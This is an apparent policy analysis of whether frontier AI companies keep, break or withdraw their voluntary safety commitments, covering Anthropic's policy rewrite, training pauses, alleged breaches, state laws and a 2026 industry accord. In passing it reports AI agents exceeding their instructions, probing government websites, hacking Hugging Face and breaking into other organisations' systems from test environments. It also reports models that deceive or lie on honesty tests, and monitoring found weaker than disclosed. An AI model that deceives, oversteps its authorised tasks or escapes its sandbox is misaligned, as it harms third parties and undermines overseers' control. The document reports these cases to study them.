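On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but said this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic's policy required the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing dangerous goals to an acceptable level. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that did not contain this requirement. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

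The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved some of the most expensive measures into the second category, including security strong enough to resist hackers working for a state. It says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The company still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model powerful enough to double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, but has not yet done so itself.

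These conditions do not cover the situation critics worry about most. Suppose Anthropic and one rival are each a month away from such a model, and the rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and its competitors would not all be careful, so the policy would not require it to delay. The 2023 text would have required it to wait until its own safeguards were ready.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must both approve any report in which the company justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with riskier competitors. Anthropic also listed safety goals with target dates, which it described as public goals rather than "hard commitments". In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever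 it thought this appropriate, as any company can without a policy.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, it had found it much harder than expected to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, future models might need some safeguards that one company could not achieve alone. As an example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

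Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic cancelled the promise before it required a pause, so the company withdrew the promise rather than breaking it.

Many outsiders disagreed and thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund say that, despite the footnote about rivals, the company gave the impression that the pause was binding and didn't correct people who believed it. Employees, customers or officials may have trusted Anthropic partly because of that impression, and they lost that assurance when the company dropped the promise. They also had no chance to object beforehand, because Anthropic published the new policy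 on the day it took effect. Google's rivals could at least respond to a public consultation before the British competition authority released Google from its cookie commitments.

There is a good argument that the old promise had become harmful. If declaring a model dangerous would force Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued, its staff had a strong reason to decide the model was not dangerous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to do this. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Gallagher sees the same pressure as a reason not to let companies judge themselves.

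Williams and Freund were initially unhappy with the change but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would not follow. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. Their main concern had been that, without the promise, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would retreat from their own commitments without publishing similar reports, and argued that a company that blames a lack of collective action should lobby harder for regulation.

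This defence is persuasive about honesty, but it gives regulators little reassurance. Before the change, officials could point to a published rule under which Anthropic would stop. Now they have to rely on the company's judgement at the moment when the pressure to continue is greatest.

The change also leaves a question about Anthropic's promise in Seoul that, in the extreme, it would not develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The Seoul text allowed companies to make changes if they explained them, and Anthropic explained this one. But if it someday judged a model's risk to be intolerable and went ahead because its rivals were worse, that would be hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise, because rewriting its own policy does not cancel a promise it made to governments.

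### The new promises so far

Anthropic has reported some progress on its published goals. By April 2026 it had launched its planned research projects on unconventional security methods. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company met its goal of building an automated system at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set these goals and judged the results itself, so its reports are weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

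The risk reports have had a more independent check. In October 2026 the research organisation METR published a review of part of one report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

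METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic kept its promise to publish a risk assessment, and it let an outside organisation, METR, examine and criticise the assessment. In February it had said that its models did not yet require an external review, so it may have done more than its policy demanded. But someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of Anthropic's monitoring. METR had advised Anthropic on the first version of the policy, under its earlier name, ARC Evals, but its conclusions give little sign that this made it lenient.

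### When a rival is less careful

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust the requirements of its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the Responsible Scaling Policy, if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

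OpenAI's clause is narrower than the one Anthropic had at the time. OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released a system, whereas Anthropic could have used its own when a rival was about to cross a capability threshold. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, while Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger from AI and press the American government to regulate.

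The weakness in both clauses is that once one dangerous model is on sale, each further company can argue that its own would add little to the total risk, and each company decides for itself whether that argument is good enough. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause and of its decision to stop requiring tests for whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Both were open changes to a promise, so they count as partial withdrawals. If OpenAI met the clause's conditions, it could weaken its safeguards without breaking the framework.

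Google DeepMind took a similar step two months before OpenAI. Its first framework, from May 2024, described pausing development or release, or taking other precautions, if a model approached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Anthropic made a similar distinction a year later.

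Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, called for the company to stop developing a model that reached the highest level of risk. The Future of Life Institute concluded in its Summer 2026 index that Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. It recommended that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse this, but did not publish the same recommendation for OpenAI or Meta. The institute's summary does not quote the passages that changed, so its claim about Meta is harder to assess than its claim about Anthropic.

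The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Its experts graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models.

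These views probably affected the grades, and the panel's description of the changes as moving the goalposts is an opinion. The finding that companies weakened their pledges depends less on opinion, because readers can compare the old and new texts. The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so it does not cover what companies did after that.

### When companies did stop

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause followed a security incident involving its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates this pause to July. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

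The second pause was broader and covered OpenAI's most capable models. Condon reported it on 26 September, after the company disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again in future. It later said the pause had ended on 1 October. The pause led to a lasting change. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 23 October that the company would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training.

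Also in late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, a head of safety at OpenAI, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving the earlier model probably cost the company some sales and gave its competitors more time.

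Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had pushed back training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve their alignment and make their weights harder to steal. It might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models rather than a delay in training.

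Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral". Public pressure was strong at the time, and more than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The delay may also have cost less than it appears. The shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, although other news could have contributed.

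| Step | What prompted it | Did an earlier published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's level 3 safeguards, May 2025 | It could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous | Yes |
| OpenAI's first pause, summer 2026 | A security incident | None cited in the news reports |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Agents exceeding their instructions | None cited in the news reports |
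| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI cited its own standards; unclear whether it had published them |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | The company's own judgement | No, according to Amodei |

These decisions count in the companies' favour. Two of the leading firms slowed down while their competitors continued, which critics had predicted firms would not do. The decisions are weaker evidence that companies keep written promises, because most of them apparently weren't covered by one. An official who had read OpenAI's framework in June could not have predicted from it when the company would stop or what it would need in order to start again.

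Written rules may still have helped indirectly. Years of writing frameworks gave these companies safety staff, tests and people with authority to object, which make it easier to pause. But a company can resume whenever it chooses, and nobody outside can hold it to a condition it set for itself a few days earlier. The pauses were also short, and nobody yet knows whether a company would stop for a year, or when doing so would clearly let a rival overtake it.

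In his proposals for legislation, Amodei asks more of all developers than Anthropic says it will do alone. He suggests that they wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic says it will try a 14-day wait.

### Alleged breaches

The most important allegation that a company broke a rule still in force concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for its ability to help with cyberattacks. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet that standard.

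OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The company said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the text was clear and did not contain this condition.

If they are right, OpenAI broke its framework. OpenAI wrote the rule and may well have intended it to be narrower, but other people could rely only on the published text. Under OpenAI's explanation, the safeguard would also depend on an ability nobody can measure, so it might never apply. No court or regulator has publicly settled the question, so this is best described as an alleged breach with fairly strong support in the framework's text.

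Gallagher reports that in August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for programming. Unless its framework contained such an exception, the release was a breach, which outsiders could identify only because xAI had published a numerical threshold.

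A February 2026 dispute over whether Google kept a promise is less clear. Google had promised to run new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model. It then released a version of Deep Think that scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations applied, and later that it had run additional ones, which it did not publish at the time. It may have kept its promise, but outsiders could not check.

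Gallagher, who works for a campaign group that investigates these companies, chose cases that looked like failures. These cases show that companies have probably broken some of their rules, but not how often.

### Laws that turn a framework into a duty

Until 2026, a company in the United States that broke its own safety framework mainly risked damage to its reputation, although general laws against deception still applied. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027.

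The Californian law treats withdrawing a promise more leniently than breaking one. A company can be fined for ignoring its framework, but to make a major change to it, the company only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that expects to miss one of its own standards therefore has a legal reason to rewrite the standard first.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents they publish to comply with the law. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says that framework is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, and says it will keep using its Preparedness Framework where its practices go beyond what the law requires. Companies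 have practical reasons to keep two documents, since laws define terms such as "catastrophic risk" in their own ways. But a company that breaks or drops a promise found only in its voluntary document may not violate SB 53.

The fines are small. Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion in early 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation would have been about 0.005 per cent of it. British drug companies paid roughly the same share of their sales in charges for breaking their advertising code. A public finding that a company had broken the law could matter more than the fine, especially to large customers and investors.

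European law allows much larger penalties. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must write and implement a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026.

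There has been little visible enforcement. The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex would have been an obvious early test of SB 53, but Gallagher, writing after 20 March 2026, reported no official action against OpenAI. By then, the White House had asked Congress to override state AI laws but had not proposed federal safety-framework requirements to replace them.

People who want stronger laws disagree about what those laws should contain. Dean Ball, a policy writer cited by Gallagher, argues that SB 53 is right not to prescribe safeguards, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to choose them well. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the technical rules, but she does not want the companies to write them either. She prefers a system like American accounting, where an expert body sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. Without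 independent standards, an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed its framework even if the framework required almost nothing.

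## How far does the earlier record apply to frontier AI?

Most of the promises in the earlier record came from companies that sold advertising, phone service, medicines or cars. Their conduct helps predict what AI companies will do only if AI companies keep or break their word for the same reasons. Some of those reasons clearly apply to AI companies, but AI companies also differ from the older ones in ways that could make them more or less reliable.

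### Why AI companies might behave the same way

Some AI developers are part of the earlier record themselves. Google and Meta both took part in the European hate speech code and paid penalties after the FTC accused them of breaking consent orders. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, owned Twitter when it left the EU's disinformation code. A company's history is still an imperfect guide, since the discount chain Target kept its promise about violent games in every test but broke a similar one about DVDs half the time.

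Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes how Google also withdrew a promise about AI itself. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project called Maven, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2021 it joined Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and it fired employees who protested against the contract. Early in 2025 it dropped the pledge, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation. Wildeford accepts that the change may have been justified, but sees a wider pattern in which companies make bold promises when the public is worried and retreat when business conditions change. Google had made this promise to its staff and the public, not to a regulator. WhatsApp similarly retreated from its assurance about users' privacy.

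The AI commitments also resemble earlier ones in how they are worded and checked. Chemical companies in Responsible Care promised "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, and the "robust internal controls" that AI companies promised the White House have no stated minimum. In both cases the companies mostly reported on themselves, and the promises carried no penalty for falling short.

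The earlier record does not imply that AI companies will break most of their promises. Drug companies fulfilled 69 per cent of the studies they volunteered to do in one year, and all twenty carmakers that promised to fit automatic brakes did so. If that record applies to AI companies, they will usually keep promises that are inexpensive and easy to check, and be less reliable on the rest. Their record since 2023 looks similar, as far as outsiders can tell.

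### Why they might be more reliable

Some AI companies say they exist to make AI safe. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that wanted advanced AI to benefit everyone, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. There are signs that these missions affect what the companies do. OpenAI carried out more of the 2023 White House commitments than any other signatory, and Anthropic adopted expensive safeguards in 2025 because its own policy required them.

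But Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause, arguing in part that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. A safety mission can therefore be a reason to drop a promise as well as to keep one, because a company that believes it is the most careful developer can always conclude that the world is better off if it stays ahead. Google, Meta and Nvidia did not start out as AI safety projects, so any argument based on a founding safety mission does not apply to them.

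Employees are another possible check. People who build a product and could easily find another job are in a good position to object when their employer breaks a promise. In July 2026 staff at the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. An online copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Few industries in the earlier record had anything like this.

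It is less clear that employers listen. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the report, executives had asked for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. Google's promise on weapons began with a staff protest, but staff could not stop the company dropping it. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also appealed to a government, which suggests they did not think their employers would solve the problem alone.

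AI executives also ask for regulation, which the phone companies and advertisers rarely did. OpenAI did so in detail in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026. It pointed out that the federal government has abilities no company can copy, such as access to classified intelligence, and listed AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House among the foundations for a national system.

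Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the proposal came out the same week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, reviewed the proposal provision by provision and argued that parts of it, including outside audits, depend on conditions that OpenAI left unstated.

A company may sincerely want a law and still neglect its promises until the law passes. In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg publicly asked governments for new internet rules, including on privacy. Four months later Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of a privacy order it was already under. Executives who ask for a law that would bind every company are often saying that acting alone would put theirs at too great a disadvantage, which is a reason to expect less from voluntary promises.

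Finally, the science is unsettled. Wildeford argues that it is very hard to write good rules for dangers nobody has studied properly, and that trying a practice voluntarily shows whether it works before it becomes law. On this view, early promises are vague because nobody yet knows what to promise. The argument is convincing for questions such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much. But companies can set a deadline and name who will check a promise without any new science, so the argument doesn't explain why some promises leave these out.

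Wildeford compares AI with early aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations and regulators later made them rules. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because Congress introduced federal licensing of pilots and aircraft in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, when American passenger airlines had barely begun.

Wildeford also points out that a promise can gain some legal force if most of the industry keeps it, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Duball reports that lawyers have already brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. But a negligence case can begin only after someone suffers harm, and if most companies do little, the standard they are held to will be low.

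### Why they might be less reliable

Pessimists most often point to competition, because a developer that skips precautions can overtake a careful one. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, told NPR that reducing the risks would require "fundamentally changing the race dynamics". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took the opposite view at the White House in September, saying the companies were "moving together as one" and innovation and safety did not conflict.

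Concern about what rivals might do led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, which is hard to reconcile with Huang's description. But OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down for several weeks in 2026 while their competitors carried on, so the most pessimistic view is also too simple. Competition also matters more for some promises than for others, because delaying a model may set a company back a lot, while hiring an auditor does not set it back at all. A delay could set a company back more than in most industries if AI models speed up the development of their successors, because a small lead could then grow.

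Delay is even more expensive because large developers sign contracts for chips and data centres years in advance, and they owe the money whether or not they release a new model. If a company owed a hypothetical $4 billion a month, it would pay $12 billion during a three-month pause for computers it could use only partly, and it might also lose sales. Few of the older promises could have required a company to interrupt its main work like this.

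Outsiders also see less of what AI companies do than they could see of earlier technology firms. The FTC could send a teenager into a shop to buy a game, and campaigners could report a hateful post and see what happened. People can test a released AI model in a similar way, but they can't see how the company trained it, how well it protects the weights, or what its own safety staff reported. Sometimes outsiders can't read the promise either. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House and leading AI companies agreed in August 2026 on a voluntary framework that the government kept private.

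AI companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents during their own tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These reports count in the companies' favour, but nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents they missed or chose not to disclose.

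The older successes also took time. Ten years of test purchases brought the share of teenagers able to buy violent games down from more than 80 per cent to 13 per cent, and Ofcom was still revising its broadband code a decade after the first version. Wildeford doubts that AI allows such slow learning, because models can go from guessing at random to beating people at a task within two or three years. Some AI failures could also be too large to learn from. In Wildeford's example, a dam collapse that killed 78 people in Pennsylvania in 1911 led to the state's first dam safety law, which the state could pass because the disaster was local.

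### The accord of September 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is a good test of these arguments because it is recent and the signatories have yet to carry out much of it. President Trump signed it on 29 September. Huang signed for Nvidia, Musk for xAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Zuckerberg for Meta, while Greg Brockman represented OpenAI and Sundar Pichai represented Google. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign this one.

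The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the government task force that oversees the accord. By then SpaceX, which owns xAI, was taking part in xAI's place. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| What the companies agreed to in September | What they agreed to in December |
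|---|---|
| Controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
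| An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board to oversee this work and receive the reports | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The news site Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the December meeting "adds heft" to the accord. It does seem to add some, because in January anyone will be able to ask a company to name its auditor, which they could not usefully do in October.

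However, most of the dates are for setting things up. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December and wait two years for the first report without missing a date. The companies also promised "minimum internal standards", which may be low if each company writes its own. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four parts commits the company to publishing what the auditor finds.

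There is no penalty for missing a deadline. The task force, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026)), but without legal powers it has few ways to act on that warning. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC, the agency best placed to punish a company for a deceptive promise.

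Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the AI accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump could still put pressure on a company informally, as he did in 2018 when Pfizer postponed its price increases after he criticised it publicly. But in 2025 he also threatened drug companies with tariffs, and he announced no comparable threat with the AI accord.

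Supporters of self-regulation see the accord as a beginning. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered. One possible next step is an industry body to set safety and security standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may let the companies create one.

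Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a body of this kind for stockbrokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and most brokerage firms must legally belong to it. An AI body without such powers would look more like the early Responsible Care, whose trade association never expelled anyone.

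### Who counts as an independent auditor?

In the accord's third part, the companies agreed to independent assessments, but the text does not define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that they did not settle who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A superficial audit could therefore satisfy the promise as well as a thorough one. Desai imagines an auditing firm that agrees to examine only a few safeguards, some of which it helped to design, and then issues a favourable report. A customer could easily take the report as approval of the whole system.

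Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of business relationships, and outside checks on audit quality. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from such rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from another part of the same industry, openly acknowledges this interest, saying that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

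The auditors' interest doesn't make them wrong. The polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, as Facebook did. In both cases, the auditors wrote reassuring reports that outsiders later questioned. Facebook's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, was large and well qualified, which suggests that qualifications alone don't make an audit reliable. Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly under new rules that included assigning them at random, but under the accord each AI company hires its own auditor.

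Strict accreditation could also keep out people who understand the models best. The accord allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so a research organisation such as METR might qualify. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was more critical than most audit opinions. Desai accepts that checking an AI system takes both technical evaluators and professional auditors. The auditor's access and freedom to publish may matter more to a regulator than its profession.

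The White House's December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, referred to an "external auditor" and left out "independent". This may be only shorthand, and the September text still applies, but a company that wanted a friendly auditor could point to the looser wording.

### How the accord scores

The older cases suggested six things that may make companies more likely to keep a promise. The accord does well on some of them, but mostly for the steps that are easiest to take.

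| Possible predictor | The accord | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost relative to profit | Yes for hiring; no if an audit leads to a delay | An auditor's fee is tiny beside the cost of holding back a model |
| A number and a date | Partly | Five dated steps, but no measure of how well the controls must work |
| Outside measurement | Weak | The company chooses the auditor, which reports to the board |
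| Few firms | Yes (6) | Probably the least important of the six |
| Credible legal backstop | Weak | No penalties, although state, European and consumer protection law may cover some of the same conduct |
| No advantage to the first firm that defects | Mostly for hiring; no for delays | A company that ignores an auditor's warning could release its model before its rivals |

The companies will probably meet most of the December and January deadlines. Forming a team, hiring a firm and holding a meeting take little money or effort, and journalists will ask about them. In this respect the accord resembles the carmakers' promise on automatic braking, which set a modest standard by a fixed date. Holding back a profitable model because an auditor found a problem would be more like keeping the European carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide, which they broke when it conflicted with selling large cars.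 These ratings are a rough guide, not probabilities.

### What a signature shows

All the best-known American developers of frontier AI except Microsoft and Amazon signed the accord. How strongly a signature indicates that a company will comply depends on who else would have signed.

In an example with invented numbers, 40 of 100 companies would do what a promise requires and 60 would not. If the promise is easy to sign, 95 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second might sign it. If it is demanding, perhaps because signatories must admit inspectors, those shares might be 90 and 30 per cent.

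| | Easy promise | Demanding promise |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories among the 40 that would comply | 38 | 36 |
| Signatories among the 60 that would not | 48 | 18 |
| Chance that a signatory will comply | 44% (38 of 86) | 67% (36 of 54) |

Before anyone signed, each company had a 40 per cent chance of complying. Signing the easy promise raises that only to 44 per cent, while signing the demanding one raises it to 67. In general, if *c* is the share of companies that would comply, *a* is the share of those that sign, and *b* is the share of the others that sign, then

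chance that a signatory will comply = *ca* ÷ (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*)

If every company signs, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the answer is *c*, the 40 per cent we started with. A promise that every company signs therefore doesn't help to tell reliable companies from unreliable ones.

Companies that sign a promise can even be less likely to comply with it than companies that don't. Companies with poor records were especially keen to join Responsible Care. If 40 per cent of all companies would comply with a promise, and 50 per cent of those companies signed it but 70 per cent of the rest did too, a signatory would have only a 32 per cent chance of complying.

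The calculation leaves out any effect that signing has on a company's conduct. Such an effect could arise if, for example, staff used the promise to win an argument with their managers, or journalists asked awkward questions. If signing the easy promise persuaded 5 of the 48 unwilling signatories to comply, the share of all signatories that comply would rise from 44 to 50 per cent. The better studies of voluntary programmes disagree about whether such effects exist, so it would be unwise to assume a large one.

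The same reasoning applies to what companies do after they sign. Hiring an auditor by 31 December is easy, so even a careless company would probably do it. A company with something to hide would be much less willing to let that auditor examine unreleased models and publish its findings, so outsiders could learn more from whether a company allows this than from the signatures in September.
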